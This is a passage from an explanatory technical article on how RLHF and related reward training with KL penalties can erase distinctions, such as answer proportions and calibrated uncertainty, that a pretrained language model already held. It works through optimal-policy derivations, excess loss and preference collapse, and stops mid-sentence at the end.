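# How reward optimisation can erase distinctions a pretrained language model already held

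## What does a pretrained model hold that a reward model can ignore?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. To build the model behind a chat assistant, developers first train a neural network to predict a large amount of text. They then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions, often by rewarding responses that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The reward is a single number for each response. The model already distinguishes common answers from rare ones, firm knowledge from guesswork, and a formal letter from a note to a friend, which is far more than one number can express. Reward training sometimes removes such distinctions even though the reward does not require this.

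### The training stages

Pretraining comes first. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Repeating the prediction token by token produces a whole completion, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, the name for all the training that follows. The probability of a full text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

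$$p(s)=\prod_t p(s_t\mid s_{<t}),$$

and pretraining adjusts the network to make $-\log p(s)$, averaged over the corpus, as small as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, present this as a likelihood fit of the ordinary kind.

Suppose writers finish a certain sentence with "coffee" 60% of the time and with "tea" 40%. A model that gives coffee a probability of 100% gets an infinite loss the first time tea turns up. A model that gives coffee 60% and tea 40% has the lowest average loss. The pretraining loss therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in its corpus, and the resulting base model reflects the corpus's variety.

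Entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, measures how spread out such a distribution is. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), a 90/10 split has 0.33, and a certain answer has zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, measures how much a distribution $p$ differs from another, $q$. It is zero when they agree, and 0.37 nats when $p$ is 90/10 and $q$ is 50/50. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right.

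In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the model on example responses to prompts, and it learns the form of a helpful answer. Liu and colleagues point out that this method is limited for tone, safety or creativity, where there is seldom one correct response to write down and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

So the next stage collects comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. A reward model is a network that learns to predict such choices by giving each prompt $x$ and response $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and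 choices is the Bradley–Terry formula,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The formula predicts an even split among annotators when two responses have equal scores, and predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring response when it leads by 1. It uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores does not change the predictions.

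Developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that returns a single score. This compresses the information severely. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the new layer would reduce 8,192 numbers describing the prompt and response to one. The annotator in the PRISM example also compressed accuracy, length and caution into a single choice.

Policy optimisation then trains the language model against the score. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. The standard objective is

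$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model this stage starts from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from it. Without the penalty, a policy can drift into odd responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole process of turning comparisons into a finished policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct. GRPO, an algorithm common in RLVR, samples a group of responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's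 average. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, so the objective contained only the reward.

### What counts as a distinction

Here, a distinction is a difference in how a model treats two responses, two degrees of certainty or two contexts. The difference must be visible in the model's probabilities, and a good verbal description of it is not enough. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents models that can state a distribution correctly when asked but fail to produce it when they answer repeatedly.

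The simplest distinctions are between equally good answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as possible responses. If a base model suggests coffee and tea in a 60 to 40 ratio, that ratio is a distinction, and a model that always suggests coffee has lost it.

A pretrained model can also hold different degrees of certainty about its answers to different questions. It might put 98% probability on Canberra as the capital of Australia, but only 30% on its best guess at a minor poet's birth year, with the rest spread over neighbouring years. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a correct guess at the birth year gets the same reward as naming Canberra.

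The remaining kind of distinction is between contexts. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an email in their own style, which requires the model to adjust its probabilities to samples of that person's writing. The paper compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on tasks that need this ability, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Accuracy fell significantly after instruction tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. On ordinary capability tests, where the examples in the prompt mostly show what the task is, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, which suggests that the loss was specific to adapting to context. However, the instruction-tuned versions had gone through more than one kind of post-training, so the loss can't be attributed to reward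 training in particular.

Responses to a prompt that receive the same reward form a reward class, and a distinction between members of a class is an ignored distinction. Reward models often ignore distinctions by design. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) requires a reward model to keep only what bears on human preference, since otherwise it fits accidents of the training comparisons. In other cases, the form of the reward can't represent the distinction. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A utility function can assign a number to each outcome, but it can't represent that she values one because of the other.

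Equal scores can also result from quite different opinions among annotators. Comparisons between coffee and tea split evenly whether every annotator is indifferent or half love coffee and half love tea, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits a score difference of zero in both cases.

It is easy to confuse an ignored distinction with one that the reward penalises or one that it ranks wrongly. Take the South African president again:

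- Two correct answers in slightly different words may get the same score. The reward ignores the difference.
- "Jacob Zuma" gets a lower score than the correct name. The reward penalises it, and training that makes the wrong name rarer is doing its job, even though the base model loses some of its variety.
- Annotators who find caveats tiresome could produce a reward model that scores a flat guess above a properly cautious answer. That reward ranks caution wrongly, and training will then remove caution because the reward asks for it.

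A more accurate reward model would correct the ranking of caution, but it would not help distinguish coffee from tea, because their equal scores may already be right.

A reward model strictly ignores a distinction only if it gives both responses exactly the same reward. Xiao and colleagues consider a case in which 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% the other. A perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model then gives the two responses rewards that differ by only 0.04, but a policy that maximises reward with no penalty still gives the majority's choice every time. Strictly ignored distinctions are most common in RLVR, where a pass-or-fail check gives every correct answer the same reward.

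### The information-loss argument

A familiar argument holds that a trained policy cannot contain information the reward left out. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from this argument as a puzzle, since moving from the raw data to a reward model can only lose information, and sampling responses from the policy during training creates none.

Mutual information makes this exact. $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing one of $X$ and $Y$ reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Here the two variables are $V$, the human values that training aims at, treated as an unknown quantity, and the policy that training produces. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) already treats a policy as carrying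 information in this way. It derives that a reward-maximising policy contains $n\log m$ bits about its world, for $n$ states and $m$ available actions, whatever the agent's internal structure.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. People's values shape their judgements, and their judgements shape the feedback they give.
2. The reward $R$ depends on $V$ only through that feedback.
3. The policy $\pi$ depends on $V$ only through $R$.
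4. Whenever $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$. This is the data-processing inequality, which *Deciding What to Model* (2022) states in this form.

Therefore

$$I(V;\pi)\le I(V;R).$$

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models two early links in the chain, human judgement and its expression in feedback, as each having limited capacity. He derives a lower bound on the learner's error that more labels alone cannot reduce. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (2024) describes a similar process as an autoencoder, a system that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Reward modelling encodes preferences in the reward model, and policy training decodes them.

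The inequality is sound. Premise 3 is the trouble. It would hold for a network that started from random weights and learned from the reward alone, but a language model starts with a great deal of text by people who praise, complain, apologise and argue, and that text depends on their values too. Write $\pi_0$ for the policy at the start of reward training. The correct bound has both sources in it:

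$$I(V;\pi)\le I(V;R,\pi_0)=I(V;R)+I(V;\pi_0\mid R).$$

The last term is the information about values that the starting policy adds to what the reward holds. As a toy example, suppose that $V$ consists of two independent coin flips, and that the reward reveals only the first and the pretraining text only the second. The policy can then hold two bits about $V$, although the original argument limits it to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same arrangement in Bayesian terms, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

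Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, offer some evidence that the extra term is not negligible for real models. They took four base models and a set of everyday moral claims and, without using human labels, searched for true-or-false labels that the model could predict well from one another and that did not contradict one another. The resulting labels agreed with crowd workers' judgements at least 81% of the time, although the smallest Llama model had scored barely above chance when questioned directly. The knowledge was uneven. On a second benchmark, the same small model improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. Agreement with crowd workers does not establish moral truth, but the argument here needs only information about what people value, which according to premise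 3 can arrive only through the reward.

Premise 2 is also doubtful, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, on how they scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom". The paper traces the difference to the probabilities of the pretrained models. Pretraining therefore influences the finished policy through both its starting weights and the reward. The reward carries leanings that did not come from the preference comparisons, so what it passes on from pretraining is not always information about human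 values.

The amount of information also doesn't determine how good a policy is. Swamy and colleagues asked why training a policy through a reward model often works better than training it directly on the preferences, despite the extra step. They found the most support for the explanation that learning to judge responses is often easier than learning to produce them, so a simple reward narrows the search for a good policy.

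### A ceiling without a floor

Both inequalities set an upper limit on the information in the policy, but no lower limit. A policy that answers every prompt with the same sentence satisfies both, however much information the reward and the starting model contained. In the case of the two coin flips, training might produce a policy that follows the first flip, which is rewarded, and no longer reflects the second. That policy holds only one of the two available bits, even though the reward did not require it to lose the other.

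Training can destroy a distinction that the pretrained model already held if the reward does not measure it. The more familiar worry is that training cannot recover a distinction the reward discards.

Maximising reward alone does not protect the proportions a pretrained model assigns to equally rewarded responses. If coffee and tea both score 1 and every other reply scores 0, a policy that splits 60/40 between them earns an expected reward of 1, and so does one that always answers coffee. Korbak and colleagues show that a policy which maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, and they stress that a perfect reward and perfect exploration would not change this. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum keeps the reference policy's 60/40 split, but practical training only approximates that optimum.

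Training can move probability from irrelevant replies to drinks, as the reward requires, and still leave the ratio of coffee to tea at 60 to 40. If that ratio moves to 95 to 5, the shift is excess loss, meaning a change the reward did not require in the relative probabilities within a reward class. Excess loss may not be a loss of information about values, since the 60/40 ratio may reflect what people like to drink or merely which websites went into the corpus.

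The reference policy is also usually not the base model. Liu and colleagues say it is typically the SFT model, while Xiao and colleagues say it is either the pretrained or the SFT model. If fine-tuning on demonstrations has already turned a 60/40 split into 90/10, a KL penalty against the SFT model keeps the policy close to 90/10. SFT may therefore erase some distinctions before reward training begins, and even flawless reward training would preserve only those that remain.

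## What would exact optimisation do to ignored distinctions?

Exact optimisation of the KL-penalised objective would leave ignored distinctions unchanged, however weak the penalty is. If a model trained with a KL penalty no longer has the reference policy's probability ratio between two responses that seem equally good, the cause must therefore be a small difference in reward, the training procedure or the limits of the network.

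### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the maximum by rewriting this objective as a distance from a target. Define the target as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

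where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\ln Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at $\pi=\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for trajectories, the sequences of steps an AI agent takes during a task, so the result is not limited to single replies.

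To get the optimal policy, then, multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescale. The scaling factor $Z$ is the same for every response, so it drops out of the ratio between any two:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

When the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio equals the reference ratio, whatever the value of $\beta$. At the exact optimum, a weak penalty therefore preserves the reference's proportions among responses with equal reward just as well as a strong one. The strength of the penalty affects only how much probability moves from low-reward responses to high-reward ones.

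Suppose a question has three correct answers, A, B and C, each with a reward of 1, and a wrong answer, D, with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives D half the probability and splits the other half among A, B and C in the ratio 6:3:1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.373 | 0.187 | 0.062 | 0.378 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.528 | 0.264 | 0.088 | 0.119 |
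| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.00005 |

The probability of a wrong answer falls from one half to almost zero as the penalty weakens. The ratio of A to B to C is 6:3:1 in every row.

The Bayesian reading by Korbak and colleagues makes this less surprising. It treats the reference policy as the prior, the reward as evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior, with $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ acting as the probability of the evidence given $y$. (A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive, but subtracting a constant from all the rewards achieves this without changing the optimum.) In Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each. If A and B get equal rewards, that ratio is 1, so the odds between them don't change.

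Filtering responses from the reference policy would produce the same policy without training. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 300 As, 150 Bs, 50 Cs and 500 Ds. The filter keeps every correct answer and keeps each D with a probability of $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, as $\beta=0.5$ requires. About 68 Ds remain, so 300 of the 568 remaining responses are As, which gives the 0.528 in the table. Because the filter treats all correct answers alike, their proportions relative to each other stay the same. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the filter removes every D, and the policy becomes the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which studies how to use language models safely as predictors, describes a similar range, from a modest update under a strong penalty to an update that treats the observation as absolute truth at the other extreme.

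### Measuring excess loss

The KL divergence from the reference policy mixes two kinds of change, the movement of probability between reward classes and the reshuffling inside them. The chain rule for KL divergence separates them. Write $\pi(c)$ for the total probability of the responses in class $c$, and $\pi(y\mid c)$ for the share of that total that goes to response $y$. Since $\pi(y)=\pi(c)\,\pi(y\mid c)$, the logarithm in the divergence splits into a sum, and averaging gives

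$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{\sum_c \pi(c)\ln\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)}}_{\text{between classes}}+\underbrace{\sum_c \pi(c)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)}_{\text{inside classes}}.$$

Expected reward depends only on the class totals $\pi(c)$. Any change in the shares inside a class adds to the penalty without increasing the reward, so an exact optimiser would keep the inside-class term, which is the excess loss in nats, at zero whatever the class totals.

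Compare the optimum for $\beta=0.5$ with a policy that is right just as often but splits its correct answers 95:4:1. This collapsed policy gives A a probability of 0.837, B 0.035, C 0.009 and D 0.119. Both policies have an expected reward of 0.881, so the reward provides no grounds for choosing between them. The inside-class divergence of the collapsed policy is

$$0.95\ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.6}+0.04\ln\tfrac{0.04}{0.3}+0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.1}\approx 0.33\text{ nats}.$$

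Only 88.1% of its responses are correct, so the excess loss is $0.881\times0.33\approx0.29$ nats. The class of wrong answers contains only D, so it adds nothing to the excess loss.

Moving probability from D to the correct answers adds 0.33 nats of divergence in either policy, which matches the inside-class divergence only by coincidence. The optimum's total divergence from the reference is therefore 0.33 nats. The collapsed policy's is 0.62, and nearly half of that comes from a change that did not increase the reward. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, prove that the policy closest to the reference that reaches a required expected reward has the same form as $\pi^*$. So no policy with an expected reward of 0.881 can be closer to the reference than 0.33 nats. With a divergence of 0.62 nats, a policy could have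 reached 98.6% correct answers and kept the 6:3:1 split.

The penalised objective favours the optimum over the collapsed policy by only $\beta$ times the excess loss. With $\beta=0.5$ that is 0.15, a substantial amount when rewards run from 0 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, call 0.001 a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, the same collapse among the correct answers would lower the objective by about 0.0003. Changing $\beta$ doesn't move the optimum inside a class, but it does change how much the objective falls when a policy misses it, and in ordinary training that drop can be tiny.

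### Preservation or bias?

GX-Chen and colleagues prove the same result about ratios and regard it as a fault. They want a trained policy to give every high-reward response a high probability. By that standard, C is too rare in the example. It is as correct as A but six times rarer, and no value of $\beta$ would change that ratio. If the reference policy produced C once in a million correct answers, the exact optimum would do so too. They put this under the heading "Reference Policy Bias Persists" in their summary for the ICLR 2026 conference.

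They also tested the result on a toy policy, a table of 100 probabilities without a neural network. The table started out uniform, and they trained it for 3,000 steps with a KL penalty. When all correct answers had equal rewards, the final policy never favoured a correct answer over another that was more likely under the reference. Since the table started out uniform, the reference's leaning came from the penalty. They argue that poor exploration is not the cause, because a small change to the rewards is enough to move the optimum itself.

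With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that has one under the reference policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that score the steps of a piece of reasoning, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse. But a nonzero probability can be too small to matter in practice. With $\beta=0.01$, D in the example has a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$, so no user would ever see it. The guarantee is of just as little practical help to a correct answer that is already extremely rare under the reference policy.

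Pan and colleagues set a stricter standard than either paper. Their ideal policy gives all acceptable answers the same probability, so A, B and C should each get about a third of the probability assigned to correct answers. They conclude that a policy can satisfy the RLHF objective by concentrating on a narrow subset of high-reward responses, but their proof shows only that the optimum is narrow where the reference policy was already narrow or where rewards differ. In the example, the narrow 95:4:1 policy is not the optimum.

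So whether the same equation describes preservation or bias depends on whether the reference's ratios are worth keeping. Suppose a researcher uses a model to estimate how people would answer a survey question, and the model's 60/40 split between two answers roughly matches the public's. A policy that kept the split would be more useful than one that evened it out. The same is true when the split reflects uncertainty, such as when the evidence leaves a historical date open between two years. But suppose a theorem has two valid proofs, and the model is twenty times more likely to produce one of them because most textbooks print it. That ratio reflects publishing habits, and a mathematician looking for an unfamiliar approach would do better without it. GX-Chen and colleagues work on problems more like the theorem than the survey. One is drug discovery, where the aim is to find many different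 promising molecules and there is no special reason to keep the proportions of the old training data.

Excess loss can't show whether a change is harmful, because it measures only how large the change is. A policy that divided its correct answers equally among A, B and C would have an excess loss of 0.21 nats, not far below the collapsed policy's 0.29. Someone who shares Pan and colleagues' ideal would consider the equal split an improvement.

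A broader objection to the Bayesian reading is that variety, if it is worth having, belongs in the objective, and closeness to a reference policy is a crude substitute. Someone who samples a model ten times hoping for ten different story ideas has no particular reason to think that matching the proportions of web text will produce them. Variety has no value in other tasks, such as route planning, where it doesn't help to sometimes recommend the second-best road. On this view, the KL penalty is mainly a practical device that keeps the policy where the reward model is still reliable, and a developer with a perfect reward could do without it.

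Korbak and colleagues partly answer this objection. Even when a user needs only one output, a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is. The most likely output is often poor, and methods that draw on the whole distribution, such as sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, can do much better. The objection is strongest for qualities a developer can name and measure, such as whether ten stories have different plots. It is weaker for distinctions nobody thought to list, because a developer can't write those into a reward and the reference policy may be the only place they exist.

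### Ideal updates without a fixed reference

The optimal-policy formula relies on a penalty against a fixed reference, which developers of reasoning models often leave out. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a related result that does without one. They consider a single ideal training step, which replaces the current policy $\pi_\theta$ with the distribution $q$ that maximises

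$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q).$$

The penalty here measures distance from the current policy, and it takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the standard objective. (They add that a similar result holds for the standard order.) The solution is

$$q^*(y)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda-r(y)}\;\pi_\theta(y),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. The multiplier $\beta/(\lambda-r(y))$ depends on the response only through its reward, so all members of a reward class grow or shrink by the same factor and their shares of the class stay the same.

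With $\beta=0.5$, one such step from the example's reference policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.618 and that of D by 0.382. A, B and C rise to 0.485, 0.243 and 0.081, so their ratio stays at 6:3:1. When every response to a prompt has the same reward, every multiplier is 1 and the step changes nothing.

Many ideal steps in a row would move the policy towards giving only correct answers while keeping the 6:3:1 split among them, even without a fixed reference. Raising the probability of correct answers does not in itself favour the most common ones, so it cannot alone explain lost variety.

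But this protection is more fragile than the one a fixed reference provides. If training with a fixed reference accidentally moves the policy to 95:4:1, the optimum is still 6:3:1, and further training can in principle bring the policy back. When each step starts from the current policy, 95:4:1 becomes the new starting point and the next ideal step preserves it, so errors can build up. Huang and colleagues name several sources of such errors in real training, including estimates from limited samples, approximations in the optimiser and the limited numerical precision of the model's parameters.

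### What the result assumes

The optimum preserves the ratio between A's and B's probabilities only if their rewards are exactly equal. If A's reward were even slightly higher, the optimum would multiply the ratio by $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$, which can be enormous when $\beta$ is small.

The result also depends on the penalty. For any $\beta$ above zero, even 0.001, the optimum is unique, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches a policy that is always correct and splits its answers 6:3:1. At exactly zero, that split is only one of many optima, so the objective no longer determines it.

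Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probability, also changes the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a bonus of strength $\eta$, the optimum contains the reference probabilities raised to the power $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$, which flattens them. If the bonus is as strong as the KL penalty, the power is one half, and A's share of the correct answers falls from 60% to 47%. With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the objective favours an even spread, so exact optimisation makes all three correct answers equally likely and removes the reference's ratios.

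An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that real training often fails to reach the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across several penalty strengths and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured.

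An exact optimum would have kept the reference's proportion of 1s to 2s among correctly formatted answers. The bias towards 1 therefore fits the paper's argument that the objective itself produces low variety. The disappearance of the other number does not fit it, unless the reference policy almost never produced that number, and a run that settled on 2 reversed the reference's bias. At least part of the collapse must have come from the training process rather than the objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives another reason to doubt that practical policies reach the penalised optimum. It reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference. A limit on total distance does not control how much of that movement happens within reward classes.

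Finally, the proof assumes the optimiser can choose the probability of every response to every prompt separately. *Direct Preference Optimization* explicitly allows any policy, but a language model uses the same fixed set of parameters for every prompt. Korbak and colleagues note that the optimal distribution may be one that no setting of those parameters can produce.

Sharing parameters across prompts can change a model's replies even where the reward is tied. Suppose a model answers two kinds of prompt equally often, and the reference policy replies formally half of the time to each. On the first kind, formal and informal replies earn the same reward. On the second, a formal reply earns 1 and an informal one 0. If formality can be set separately for each kind, the optimum with $\beta=0.5$ leaves the first at 50% formal and raises the second to 88%. If a single parameter sets the formality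 of all replies, the optimum is 73% formal on both kinds. The first kind therefore becomes more formal even though its rewards are exactly tied, the penalty is in place and the optimiser has made no mistake.

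## What happens when the reward is almost, but not quite, indifferent?

A learned reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same reward, so the optimum rarely preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy. A neural network computes the reward from the whole text, so replacing one word with a synonym usually changes the reward slightly. With a weak KL penalty, these slight differences in reward cause large changes in the ratio.

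The human judgements behind the scores are often not exact ties either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset that includes both ratings of single responses and comparisons of pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. They also favoured the response they saw second, by a margin of 5.1%, perhaps because it was fresher in their minds or because stronger models had written more of the second responses. Some of these preferences may reflect real differences in quality and others may be accidents of the procedure, but a reward model learns from all of them.

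Sampling error would break ties even if people had no preference. If 100 indifferent annotators compare coffee with tea, the result will typically miss an even split by about five votes, and a 55:45 split implies a reward gap of 0.20. Reducing the typical error in that gap to 0.01 would take about 40,000 comparisons of that one pair. Reward models pool evidence across many prompts, which reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

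### From a small gap to near-certainty

At the optimum, a reward gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. GX-Chen and colleagues identify this exponential effect and the reference policy's bias as two reasons for mode collapse.

When 51% of annotators prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, the reward gap is $\ln(51/49)\approx0.04$. If the reference policy suggests the two drinks equally often and $\beta=0.01$, the exponent is 4. The odds of coffee over tea then grow by a factor of about 55, so the optimal policy suggests coffee 98% of the time. The table gives the majority answer's share under the optimal policy for several splits, again with equal reference probabilities.

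| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 98% | above 99.9999% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |

At $\beta=0.001$, a preference split of 50.1 to 49.9 is enough to produce a 98:2 split in the trained policy's outputs. The reference policy does little to prevent this. If it produced tea over coffee by 60 to 40, the 51:49 preference for coffee would still bring coffee to 97% at $\beta=0.01$.

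People gain very little from this change. Annotators would choose the 98:2 policy's reply over the even policy's about 50.5% of the time.

Coffee and tea now have different rewards, so they belong to different reward classes, and the optimum does only what the objective specifies. The resulting loss therefore doesn't count as excess loss, even though it comes from a difference in reward that nobody meant to enforce.

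### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained policy practically disregards a minority preference. They hold that a policy should give each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so a 51:49 preference should produce a 51:49 split in answers. They apply this standard only to prompts without a single correct answer.

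They argue that standard RLHF would fail this test even with a perfect reward model. At $\beta=1$, the optimal odds between two responses are the reference odds multiplied by the human preference odds, so the policy matches people's preferences only if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but the model expresses a 90:10 preference. A reference policy that favoured apples by 79 to 21 would be enough to cause this.

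Suppose, as an extreme case, that the reference policy favours one response by 99 to 1 while 80% of people prefer the other. At $\beta=1$, the trained policy still gives the unpopular response 96% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would correct that error but exaggerate the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues calculate that at $\beta=0.1$, when more than 70% of people prefer a response, the trained policy gives it more than 99% of the time.

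Preference collapse can happen in two ways. When it comes from a lopsided reference policy, training has kept the original ratio and erased no distinction. A small $\beta$ can also cause it by making training change the ratio, which may erase a distinction.

The paper tested whether reference policies are lopsided in practice by sampling two responses to each prompt from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open language models. The reference policy's relative preference between the two responses was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. The paper suggests that length may be responsible, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and shrinks quickly as the text grows. If so, we can infer little about the models' opinions from this finding, since a short recommendation of coffee and a long one would differ in probability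 just as much. Measuring a model's leaning towards coffee would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways of recommending it.

The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)-\ln\pi(y)\,].$$

Xiao and colleagues derived the penalty by asking which function of a response's probability alone would make the preference-matching policy optimal. This condition is a differential equation whose only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, is $-\ln\pi(y)$. Its average over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy.

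Without the reference policy, the objective no longer protects against gibberish, and the first version failed to produce natural text. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF, and one Llama response repeated "thank" many times. There are far more meaningless strings than meaningful ones, and the reward model scores them too. The final version therefore uses the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and keeps a KL penalty below it.

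This conditional method reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) on Llama-2-7B with $\beta=1$, and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) on OPT-1.3B with $\beta=0.1$. When Llama also used $\beta=0.1$, its largest reduction was 13%.

The experiments also divide the reward by $\beta$ when computing the target they score the policy against, so the target becomes sharper whenever the policy does. They therefore test how far the reference policy pulls the trained policy away from the reward model, not how much a weak penalty exaggerates a 51:49 preference. In the Llama run with the 29% improvement, the output was less varied than under standard RLHF, with an entropy of 0.79 against 1.05.

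### Preferences raised to a power

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the effect of a weak penalty in one line. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to the only alternative, the Bradley–Terry reward of $y$ is $\ln p$ plus a constant, and $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $p^{1/\beta}$. The optimal policy is therefore

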